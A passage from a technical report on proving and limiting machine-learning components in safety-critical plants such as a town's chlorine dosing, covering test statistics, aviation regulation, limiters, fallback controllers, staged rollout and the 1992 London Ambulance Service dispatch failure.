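For the fourth step, let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in any one image. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. If p is 0.1, the sum is about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the allowance. The detector reaches the full allowance when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one image in ten is accurate enough here because it gets 12 chances to detect each sign.

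The fifth step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far a measured average can be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

In this formula, ε is the largest acceptable measurement error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. The formula then gives 26,393 independent images. Halving ε would roughly quadruple the number of images.

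The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Consecutive images from a moving camera are very similar, so whatever hides the sign in one is likely to hide it in the next. Suppose the network misses 9 percent of images in ordinary light, but misses every image on the one approach in 1,000 when low sun shines into the camera. Its overall miss rate is about 9.1 percent, which meets the requirement of 10 percent, but the system misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the allowance.

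Pai recognizes that the images are not independent and argues that the formula is for setting requirements, while engineers must verify the finished detector on realistic sequences. This division of work is reasonable, but the low-sun example shows that meeting the image requirement cannot guarantee that the system meets its target. Engineers should therefore accept or reject the detector based on the test on whole approaches.

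The example also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the camera works. A rule that needed only five detections out of 12 would let the network miss about 17 percent of images, but it would also make false alarms more likely. Pai plans to add false alarms to the method and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

The town can set its target the same way. Suppose its hazard analysis allows the dosing program one dangerously low dose in 10,000 hourly decisions, or about one every 14 months, because the operator and a corrected alarm should catch most of them. The managers then have a target based on their own plant and can ask how much testing would support it.

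### How long the testing takes

If the program has a chance p of failing on each decision, its chance of getting through n independent decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The town wants this chance to be no more than 5 percent, so that a program as bad as p would pass the test at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. Rearranging gives the number of decisions:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

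| Failure rate to rule out | Decisions without a failure | Time at one decision an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | About 3,400 years |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick estimate of the answer. If the program fails once during the test, the town needs about 47,400 decisions instead of 29,956 to support the same claim, and collecting them would take 5.4 years. For Pai's sign detector, supporting the allowance of two in 10,000 would require 14,978 independent approaches without a missed sign.

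The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which hourly doses are not. A storm that lasts 30 hours is closer to one trial than to 30. In the extreme case where all of a day's decisions succeed or fail together, the town would need 29,956 days, or 82 years.

It also assumes that the test conditions match those in service. If storms make up 1 percent of the hours, a test of 29,956 hours includes only about 300 hours of storms. Even if all of them go well, the program could still fail in one storm hour out of 100. This matters because a low dose is most dangerous to the town during a storm. Somebody also has to recognize every failure. A bad dose will count as a success if nobody measures the residual afterward.

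The town may not have to wait 3.4 years, because engineers can run the program on old records. If they know the dose and the residual for a past hour, they can subtract the residual from the dose to estimate the demand, then calculate whether the program's dose would have been enough. Ten years of records contain about 87,600 hours, so the developers could train on six years and keep almost four for the test. But the records have to be good enough and still match the new computers' readings.

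Retraining can restart the count because it produces a different model. Engineers can run the new version on the same held-back records in minutes, but each repeat provides weaker evidence. If the developers see which hours the first version got wrong and adjust the second until it gets them right, they have in effect trained it on the test. The new version then needs fresh records, which the town can collect only in real time.

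### Whether other evidence can close the gap

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, set out the limits of this kind of testing in 1993. Both pairs wrote about conventional software in systems such as airliners, where a catastrophic failure may have to occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, without other strong evidence, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. Butler and Finelli argued that building several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers can't show by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

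Conventional flight software has therefore never passed a 3,400-year test, and regulators accept it largely because of how its developers built it. A learned component also lacks some of that evidence from the development process. Researchers hope to make up for the loss in three main ways.

Simulation is the quickest way to gather evidence. A computer could work through 30 million simulated hours of river water in a reasonable time, and simulated storms are a good way to find failures before a real storm causes them. But the resulting failure rate applies only to the simulated river. If the simulator leaves out a kind of pollution that uses up chlorine, even a billion simulated hours won't include it. To claim a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, the engineers would need real data showing that dangerous conditions missing from the simulator occur less than once in 10 million hours.

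Formal verification proves a property mathematically, so it does not depend on sampling. For a small network, an engineer may be able to prove that the dose never falls below 1.5 milligrams per litre for any combination of readings within the envelope. This is stronger evidence than any number of tests, but only for that narrow claim. A dose of 1.5 is enough when the demand is 1.2 but too low in a storm when the demand is 1.9. Nobody can specify the correct dose for every condition, which is why the town needs a learned program. Zheng and colleagues, who focus mainly on much larger models in vehicles and robots, report severe difficulties in both scaling the proofs and specifying what to prove. They recommend concentrating on parts of the system where engineers can define correct behaviour.

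A learned component that imitates an existing algorithm is an exception, because the algorithm can provide the correct answers for testing. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots in place of a slower conventional calculation. Engineers can check a network like this against the original calculation on millions of cases without waiting for real-world results, though they still have to choose realistic cases.

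Field data from other sites can also help. If 43 plants ran the same fixed program, they would together collect 29,956 hourly decisions in 29 days, but they would still need 79 years to support a rate of one in 10 million. If each plant trained its own model, data from the other 42 would provide little evidence about the model in this town.

Different conditions are a further difficulty. Imagine a program that fails once in 100,000 hours of ordinary weather and once in 100 hours of storms. At a works with storms 1 percent of the time, its overall rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. At one with storms 5 percent of the time, the same program fails almost five times as often. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, deal with this by dividing the operating envelope into situations and keeping a separate count of successes and failures for each. They also give each situation a measure of uncertainty.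 For a claim with two possible outcomes, the usual version is:

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (number of observations + 2)

The uncertainty is less than 0.0001 after 29,000 hours of dry weather, but still 0.2 after eight hours of storms. The method then combines the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. In tests on artificial data and on a network that finds people and vehicles in road images, the method revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate would hide.

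Such a method shows an owner where to collect more data but does not provide any, and dividing the records into eight situations leaves fewer observations in each. The original limit has held up well for very low failure rates. But for a target of one in 10,000, old records, simulated storms and data from similar plants could together make a convincing case. An owner should try to design the system so that the learned component only has to meet a target like that, for example by leaving the worst failures to an independent protection function.

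### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Regulators have similarly kept learned components away from the most critical jobs. Aviation has the most developed proposals, but neither EASA nor the FAA has binding rules specific to machine learning. Developers still have to satisfy the ordinary safety rules, and they agree with the regulator case by case on what additional evidence to provide.

| Document | Status | Models that keep learning in service |
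|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance from March 2024 | Excluded for now, since EASA initially accepts only models that finish training before use |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft from June 2026 | Broader range of training methods, including reinforcement learning |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications from November 2025 | Covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with other techniques to follow |
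| FAA's Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Published strategy from 2024 | Excluded from initial approvals |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the joint aviation standard | Still a draft in June 2026 | No obvious place for them, since developers carry a finished model into the product |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety | Part 3 still a committee draft in April 2026 | Not mentioned in the scope of Part 1 |

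In EASA's guidance, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human involvement. Issue 2 covers the first two levels. The draft of the next issue, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). A developer can finish that training before delivery, so its inclusion does not mean that EASA would accept a model that keeps changing in service.

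The agency's formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. NPA 2025-07, which EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act, would set general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month consultation period. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards those requirements.

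The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe one of the first, the Collins altitude adviser. The company chose a function at level D, the second lowest in DO-178C, where the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating envelope, and the training data and process. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document. The case is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about components that people can't easily ignore.

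Manufacturers hope that ED-324/ARP6983 will let them prepare one set of evidence for both regulators. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American partner SAE International have worked on the standard together since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Around then, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B, which EASA's initial policy also excludes.

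EASA's main concern was that the draft would arrive too late to support the agency's own rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't cover the delivered model enough. In meetings with industry, FAA staff have asked for evidence about the delivered model, including its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the envelope.

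The FAA has the stronger argument. A good process is strong evidence that conventional software is safe because reviewers can trace each requirement into the code. They can trace requirements only partway into a learned component, so a developer could follow every step and still deliver a model that fails when the sun is low. Process evidence is still useful, since test results mean very little if nobody knows where the test data came from.

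None of the aviation documents applies to a waterworks. The closest match is ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which DIN, the German standards institute, describes as requirements to use alongside existing functional-safety standards. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The comment period on Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is finished, the town's assessor can use the earlier TR 5469. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so before the tests begin, the managers and the assessor should agree in writing on what evidence would be enough.

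## Limiting what the component can do

Even if the dosing program meets its target of one dangerously low dose in 10,000, the town should expect one about every 14 months. Whether anyone falls ill then depends on the rest of the plant. Engineers can have a person approve each dose, restrict the doses the program may set, or let a simpler controller take over. They can also rely on separate protection, one-way data links, and operators who can run the plant by hand.

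### Advice and hard limits

If the program only gives advice, a bad dose reaches the water only when an operator accepts it. But handling the advice can take so much of the operator's time that the tool becomes useless. In 2016 Google began using a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so Google let the system control the cooling directly.

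Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, had a similar experience with a tool for choosing which reserve power to call on. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that control-room staff hardly used it as an adviser, partly because it took so much time, and that the company brought in interns to help. Swissgrid then made the tool fully automatic between January and May 2025. Advice can also fail when busy staff accept it without checking.

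When a learned component acts directly, engineers can put a limiter, a short piece of conventional code, between it and the controller. The limits belong outside the model because methods for teaching a model its limits need much more research before they can guarantee safe behaviour, according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025).

The simplest limit is a fixed range. If the limiter rejects any dose outside 1.8 to 3.0 milligrams per litre, a corrupted output of 0 or 20 does no harm. But a fixed range can't stop a dose that is within the range but wrong for the conditions, such as 1.8 in a storm.

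Engineers can also limit how quickly the output changes. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel cooling that may move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so closing a fully open valve takes at least 50 minutes. That gives staff time to notice a fault. At the water works, however, a controller limited to changes of 0.1 milligrams per litre an hour would take seven hours to respond fully to a storm that raises chlorine demand by 0.7 milligrams per litre. The town should restrict reductions in the dose tightly but increases only loosely, since the trip already guards against too much chlorine.

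A series of permitted actions can still lead to a broken limit. Suppose a learned pump scheduler has to keep a tank at least a quarter full, and it lets the level fall to 30 percent by six in the morning to save electricity. That is within the limit, but when the town's demand rises later that morning, even running the pumps at full power can't keep the level above a quarter. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) shows that just moving each output into the permitted range can lead to a point where no permitted action remains. The limiter also has to account for later conditions and leave enough margin to recover.

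The limits themselves can also be wrong. The best public account of this is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports live trials on two cooling plants, one at a university and one at a commercial building. Every five minutes, the system generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 limits on the settings themselves. It discarded any combination that it predicted would break one of 24 further limits on the results, such as temperatures. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and the building's own control system could still alter that choice.

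In practice, some limits conflicted, so they could not all be satisfied at once. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The researchers had to resolve these problems with the facility managers and Trane, the company that supplied the building controls. An owner can find many such errors with little effort by checking the old controller's past decisions against the proposed limits before the learned component starts.

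Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that KICT, a Korean research institute, uses seven learned models to predict coagulant doses an hour apart, and software to test each dose on a simulated plant before the real one receives it. Over a 12-week test, the real plant used 6.88 percent less chemical. Testing in simulation can catch a dose that is within range but wrong for the day's water. The check is much weaker if engineers build the simulation and the models from the same records, because both may then make the same mistakes.

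### A simpler controller that takes over

A limiter corrects one output at a time. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, replaces the whole controller when necessary. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the design has a learned controller, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, a monitor and a switch. The learned controller runs while the plant is well inside its safe region. When the monitor detects that the plant is nearing the edge of that region, the switch hands control to the simpler controller. Engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller work, which is much easier than proving that the learned controller does.

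The switch has to act early enough. At the water works, the natural fallback is the retuned conventional controller. The residual instrument takes 45 minutes to show the effect of a new dose, so a monitor that relied on it would let the program under-dose the water for that long before reacting. If the program wrongly cut the dose from 2.0 to 1.5, the residual would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and the measure of disinfection after 30 minutes would fall from 24 to 9. A better monitor would compare each dose with the one the conventional controller would have set, and switch immediately if the program's dose was more than, say, 0.3 lower.

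The owner has to maintain two controllers and gives up some performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the learned controller's freedom depends on how large a safe region engineers can certify for the backup. If their proof is very cautious, the switch will often act unnecessarily.

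The thresholds matter too. The hotel system can promote its learned controller from shadow mode after five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 0.40, and it demotes the controller if the measured rate reaches 0.60. Limits this loose may be tolerable where the risk is a stuffy hotel room, but they would be reckless for drinking water. Ali and colleagues have run the controller only in shadow mode, on 104 cooling units, so they don't yet have evidence of how well the switch protects a working building.

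A fallback also has to be able to do the job. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, uses a learned program to set two valves on a distillation column. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by the supplier, describes how operators first typed in the program's settings by hand. The program then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant still uses it. Staff said they could simply stop it and return to the normal control system, but that system had never managed to control these valves, which is why operators used to set them manually. The fallback is therefore manual control, which depends on operators remembering how to do it.

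During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the program. Owners should tell all operators in advance that they can stop it without asking.

### How an untouched trip can become less adequate

Yokogawa has since installed similar programs at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that early results include a 10 to 15 percent reduction in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and a reduction of about 5 percent in power use. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact".

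This is sensible, because separate protection can prevent the worst accidents whatever the program does. But the equipment and regular tests cost money, and the protection can cause problems when it acts. For example, when the town's trip stops the dosing, water enters the tank with no chlorine until an operator steps in. To guard against too little chlorine as well, the town could add an independent sensor that closes the outlet valve when the residual is low, but a false alarm would then cut off the water supply.

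Even if nobody touches a trip, it may become less adequate if the plant needs it more often. Engineers call each occasion when it has to act a demand (unrelated to the chlorine demand of the water). For a trip that rarely has to act:

hazard rate = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on demand

Suppose the town's trip fails on one demand in 1,000, and the residual reached the high limit once in ten years under the operators' control. The hazard rate is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.

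The learned program may run closer to the limit. If it predicts a storm, it raises the dose to 2.7 so that the residual will be 0.8 when the water takes up 1.9. If the storm misses the river, the water takes up only 1.2 and the residual rises to 1.5. Suppose that such episodes, along with ordinary faults, increase the demands on the trip to 0.8 a year. The hazard rate is then 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 a year, or one accident in 1,250 years, which is eight times the previous rate even though the trip is as reliable as before.

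Restoring the original hazard rate would require a trip that fails on no more than one demand in 8,000. For a simple trip, the probability of failure on demand is about half its yearly failure rate multiplied by the years between tests. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses an illustrative rate of one undetected dangerous failure per million hours for a sensor, or about 0.0088 a year. If the town's sensor fails at this rate and the rest of the trip never fails, testing every 12 weeks gives the original failure probability of one in 1,000. Reaching one in 8,000 would require a test about every ten days. According to the paper, very frequent tests disrupt operations and wear out the equipment.

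The simple multiplication stops working when demands are frequent. At 100 demands a year, it would predict an accident every ten years, even though the trip itself breaks less than once a century. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, therefore uses a different measure above one demand a year: the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a simple trip that covers both cases:

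hazard rate = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here λ is the trip's failure rate per year, D is the number of demands per year and T is the number of years between tests. With the town's figures, the results are:

| Demands a year | Simple multiplication | King's formula | Average time between accidents by King's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | About 10,000 years |
| 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | About 1,300 years |
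| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | About 170 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0088 | About 114 years |

As demands become more frequent, the hazard rate approaches the trip's failure rate, because a demand will soon follow any failure of the trip. The standard also grades protection from level 1 to level 4, with level 4 the most reliable. The same trip is near the top of level 2 by the first measure but only near the top of level 1 by the second.

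Designers can badly misjudge how often a plant needs its protection. King describes an oil and gas project whose designers expected a pressure trip to act rarely, until staff with experience of similar plants estimated 22 demands a year. At the water works, even 0.8 demands a year means only one every 15 months, so counting them would take too long. The engineers should instead count how often the residual gets most of the way to the limit, and compare this with records from before the program started.

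### One sensor for two jobs

The calculation assumes that the program's errors are independent of the trip's failures. Suppose the managers save money by letting the program use the trip's chlorine sensor, and the sensor slowly starts to read too low.

1. The true residual is 0.8, but the sensor reads 0.4.
2. The program raises the dose by 0.4 to bring the reading back to 0.8, which makes the true residual 1.2.
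3. The sensor drifts further, and the program keeps adding chlorine.
4. The trip does nothing, because its sensor still reads 0.8.

One fault has both created the demand and disabled the protection. If every dangerous sensor failure did both, the hazard rate would be about 0.0088 a year, 11 times the 0.0008 from the simple sum. If only one in ten did, these failures would still add about 0.0009 a year, more than doubling the total.

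Sensor drift is common enough to take seriously. Luo and colleagues found it in their cooling trials by comparing sensors that should have given the same temperature, and the readings jumped after recalibration. Their learned controller had adapted to some of the miscalibration, which helped save energy. In a plant with a shared safety sensor, such adaptation could also hide a failing instrument from the staff.

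The town should buy a second sensor and set an alarm for when the two disagree. The two sensors may still share a power supply, a sample pipe or a technician who calibrates both with the same bad reference solution. Copies of the same software also share faults, as Ariane 5's two inertial reference units did. According to *GURU*, the established defence at nuclear plants is to use different designs. A learned backup trained on the same records as the main program would therefore be a poor choice.

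### One-way links and manual operation

If a learned program runs on a supplier's computers, the connection to them gives an attacker or a faulty update a route to the pumps. A one-way link carries readings out of the control network but nothing back in. The program can't set a dose over such a link, so the town would have to use it only for advice or run it inside the control network, where updates are harder.

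The storm warning would work well with a one-way link, because the program could show it on a separate screen. The link loses its value if someone later adds a return connection for remote maintenance. The link can also stop without anyone noticing, so the screen should show the age of the latest reading. A one-way link doesn't prevent a shared sensor from sending the same wrong reading to both the trip and the program.

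Manual operation is the last resort when the automatic controls fail. Statnett, Norway's grid operator, includes a fully manual fallback in its plans for automated balancing. Manual operation requires enough trained staff on every shift, and they need regular practice. At the water works, an operator can control the dose by hand by changing it about twice a day, but a plant that needs a decision every five minutes may have to slow down or partly shut down before people can take over.

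Blue Dot Network lists as an advantage that K-water's Hwaseong plant no longer relies on manual intervention in a crisis. However, the water is most likely to differ from the training data during heavy rain. Shin shows that K-water has separate models for heavy rain, high turbidity and algae, which should help. Shin does not mention limits on the models' outputs or an independent trip, and other water companies would need to know whether the plant has them before copying the design.

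### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, recommends several of these measures. It has four principles:

1. Understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them.
2. Consider whether AI suits the particular job, and whether an established method would do it.
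3. Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies also sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, which divides an industrial network into layers, with the physical equipment at the bottom.

| Layer | What is there | The agencies' examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and pumps | These supply data for training models |
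| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control of one process or line | Models that warn operators about early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve office work, and analysis of exported plant data |

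The town's storm warning fits easily into layer 2 or 3. The examples for those layers mostly inform people, but the hourly dosing program goes further. The layer 1 example of maintaining a safe state is surprising, because it is close to a protection function, where a learned component is hardest to justify.

The agencies advise firmly against using language models for safety decisions, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. Using one to explain another program's recommendations is less risky. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'* describes plans to do this for K-water, whose operators have struggled to understand why the AI makes its recommendations. But an operator could still accept a bad dose if the explanation is convincing.

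CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, to prefer links that only send data out, and to set thresholds for returning to conventional or manual control. They also suggest contracts that let the operator disable AI features. This advice is voluntary and does not specify the thresholds. The automatic systems at Fadhili, Hwaseong and Swissgrid already act with little or no human approval of individual decisions. An owner who wants to do the same will need a safety case for the particular plant.

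### How much benefit remains

If the limits keep a learned component close to what the old controller would have done, there may be little reason to install it. Google deliberately kept its cooling system within a narrow range, and Gamble and Gao accept that this traded off against energy savings. ENEOS staff say that their program sometimes works the valves in ways that people would never think of, and a limit based on past practice could forbid those actions. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates from a year of records that better control could have saved up to 82.1 megawatt-hours. A stricter review of the proposed actions reduced that to 13.4 megawatt-hours, about 16 percent of the original estimate.

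Other results are more encouraging. Google's system was saving about 30 percent of cooling energy within months, despite the narrow range. The trials by Luo and colleagues saved 9 and 13 percent with all their limits in place, compared with conventional controllers that engineers had tuned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats these trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The loss varies from plant to plant, so an owner has to measure it.

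In the trials, the researchers gave control to the learned system and the conventional one on alternate days, discarded the first two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. A water works could do the same, matching hours by the river's temperature and cloudiness and keeping the limiter on throughout.

Engineers can make a rough estimate earlier, during shadow running. Suppose the conventional controller's dose is 2.0. The learned program's proposed dose is 0.04 lower in half of all hours, 0.2 lower in a tenth, and the same in the rest. The limiter allows a reduction of at most 0.1.

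average reduction without the limiter = (0.5 × 0.04) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.04, or 2 percent

average reduction with the limiter = (0.5 × 0.04) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.03, or 1.5 percent

Three-quarters of the saving remains, and in ordinary water the lowest measure of disinfection rises from 18 to 21. If the same proportions hold for the other chemicals, the town's extra saving falls from £8,000 a year to £6,000, so a program that was already losing money loses slightly more. At a works with ten times the chemical bill and the same extra costs of £21,000 a year, the saving falls from £80,000 to £60,000, and the program is still worth having.

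## Bringing the component into service

The town's dosing program has passed its tests on old records, and engineers have added a limiter, a fallback controller and a separate trip, but it has not yet dosed any water. The managers can introduce it in four stages: shadow running, a limited trial in which staff can ignore it, wider use, and removal of the old method. Before shadow running begins, they should write down what the program must achieve to move on and what would stop it, because those decisions are much harder to make fairly after two years of work, when the launch date is already public.

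### Four stages at the water works

Suppose a disinfection measure below 15 counts as dangerously low at this plant. This figure and the others in the table are examples, and another plant would need its own.

| Stage | Test for starting | What staff measure | What stops it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The program has passed its tests on old records and runs on the computer that will do the real job | The residual that each proposed dose would have left, and any late or missing readings | Three dangerously low doses in a year | Disconnect the program, which changes nothing at the plant |
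| Limited trial | A year of shadow running below that limit, an explanation for every low dose, and operators who finished training in the past month | How often operators reject a dose, who turned out to be right, and how long each check takes | An operator accepts a dangerously low dose | The operator sets the dose from laboratory tests, as before |
| Wider use | Six months of the trial, a test of whether operators notice bad doses, and a live test of the fallback | Actual residuals, alarms, and how often the limiter or fallback acts | A dangerously low dose reaches the water, or the fallback takes over more than twice in a month | The conventional controller takes over at once, and an operator can take over from it |
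| Removal of the old method | A year of wider use in every season, and a successful manual drill by every operator | Drill results and the time it takes to return to manual dosing | A failed drill | Staff restore the daily laboratory routine, using equipment the works has kept |

During shadow running the program's doses never reach the water, so nobody can observe their effect. At the works, engineers can calculate it from the operator's dose and the measured residual, as they did with the old records. If the demand was 1.2 milligrams per litre, a proposed dose of 1.6 would have left a residual of 0.4, which over 30 minutes in the tank would have given a disinfection measure of 12. The calculation is harder for an ambulance service. If a program had sent a different ambulance at nine o'clock, every vehicle might have been somewhere else by ten, so shadow running can only show whether each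 separate choice was sensible.

Operators should not see the proposed doses at this stage. An operator who sees a proposed dose of 1.8 may adjust the real dose towards it, and the program would then already be affecting the plant.

The limit of three bad doses follows from the target of one per 10,000 hourly decisions. A program that exactly meets this target has a 58 percent chance of producing at least one bad dose in a year of 8,760 hours, so rejecting it after one would be too strict. Its chance of producing three or more is only about 6 percent. Engineers should therefore pause after each bad dose to explain it, and reject the program at the third. Several bad hours in the same storm count as one event.

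A year is also too short to learn much about storms. If storms make up 1 percent of the hours and last about 30 hours each, a year will include about three. The limited trial and the early months of wider use should therefore cover only ordinary water, and an operator should take over whenever the conductivity alarm sounds. Use during storms comes last, and reaching that stage may take several years unless the old records supply more examples.

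In the limited trial, operators can compare their doses with the program's at the two times a day when they already set one. Each operator writes down a dose before looking at the program's. If the two differ by more than 0.2, the operator runs another laboratory test before choosing. This gives about 360 comparisons in six months. But if the program makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions, the trial will almost certainly not include one, so it won't show whether the operators would notice. The managers can test this on a training simulator by planting 20 bad doses among 100 and counting how many the operators accept.

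*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests AI agents using a regulated assessment framework of the sort that instructors use for trainee controllers. Passing such a test would be a reasonable condition for starting a trial, though it would include far fewer rare situations than a controller meets over a career.

### London switches to automatic dispatch

The London Ambulance Service shows what can happen without such conditions. In the early 1990s it handled 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day on paper. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), a call taker wrote the details on a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to colleagues, who checked for duplicate calls and used radio reports and a box of notes about each vehicle to choose an ambulance.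 The whole process was meant to take three minutes.

Managers wanted a computer to do most of this. Tracking equipment would report each ambulance's position, and crews would press buttons on a terminal to show whether they were free. The software would then propose the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call taker could send it without involving anyone else. No other British emergency service had automated so much. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months for a ready-made system and much longer for a new one. The service signed a contract with Systems Options, a small software company, in August 1991 and planned to have the whole system working by 8 January 1992.

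London missed the date and brought in parts of the system over the next nine months. Staff began by taking calls on the computer and printing them out, and later used the tracking data while still choosing ambulances themselves. London had no tests for moving between these stages. Programmers kept changing the software, and nobody tested the whole system together. One error made the software fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and the suppliers didn't correct it until October.

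At seven in the morning on 26 October 1992, managers at the London Ambulance Service made all the remaining changes at once. They combined three divisions into one covering all of London, rearranged the control room, removed the paper records, separated the staff who chose ambulances from the radio operators, and told staff to use only the computer's proposals. The system still had 81 known faults, including two in a category that the service defined as preventing the system from operating until they were fixed.

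The trouble then grew in a loop:

1. The computer had the wrong position or status for some ambulances. The causes included radio blackspots, overloaded channels, faulty equipment, and crews who pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle.
2. It sent ambulances that were not the nearest, or sent several to one incident. It also knew of fewer free ambulances, so each search took longer.
3. Every mismatch produced a message for staff to sort out. Unanswered messages generated more messages, the system slowed down, and some items scrolled off the top of the screen before anyone dealt with them.
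4. Patients waited longer and rang again. The extra calls tied up the call takers, and the average time to answer the phone peaked at about ten minutes.
5. Crews became frustrated with late and wrong instructions. Some probably pressed buttons out of order or took another vehicle, which gave the computer even worse information.

Early in the morning there were few calls, and staff could keep up with the errors. They lost control as the calls increased, though the day was not exceptionally busy and the service carried fewer patients than its October average. A trial in quiet hours would therefore have been poor evidence that the system could handle busy ones. On the afternoon of 27 October, control room staff went back to using printed forms and choosing the ambulances themselves.

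This arrangement worked fairly well until shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, when the system slowed and then locked up. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle. When the memory ran out, the backup server did not take over, because Systems Options had never set it up to work with the printers. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, and went back to paper. It was a quiet hour, so the disruption was small.

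Newspapers blamed the October failure for a number of deaths, but the South West Thames Regional Health Authority reported that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death.

### Separating automation from haste

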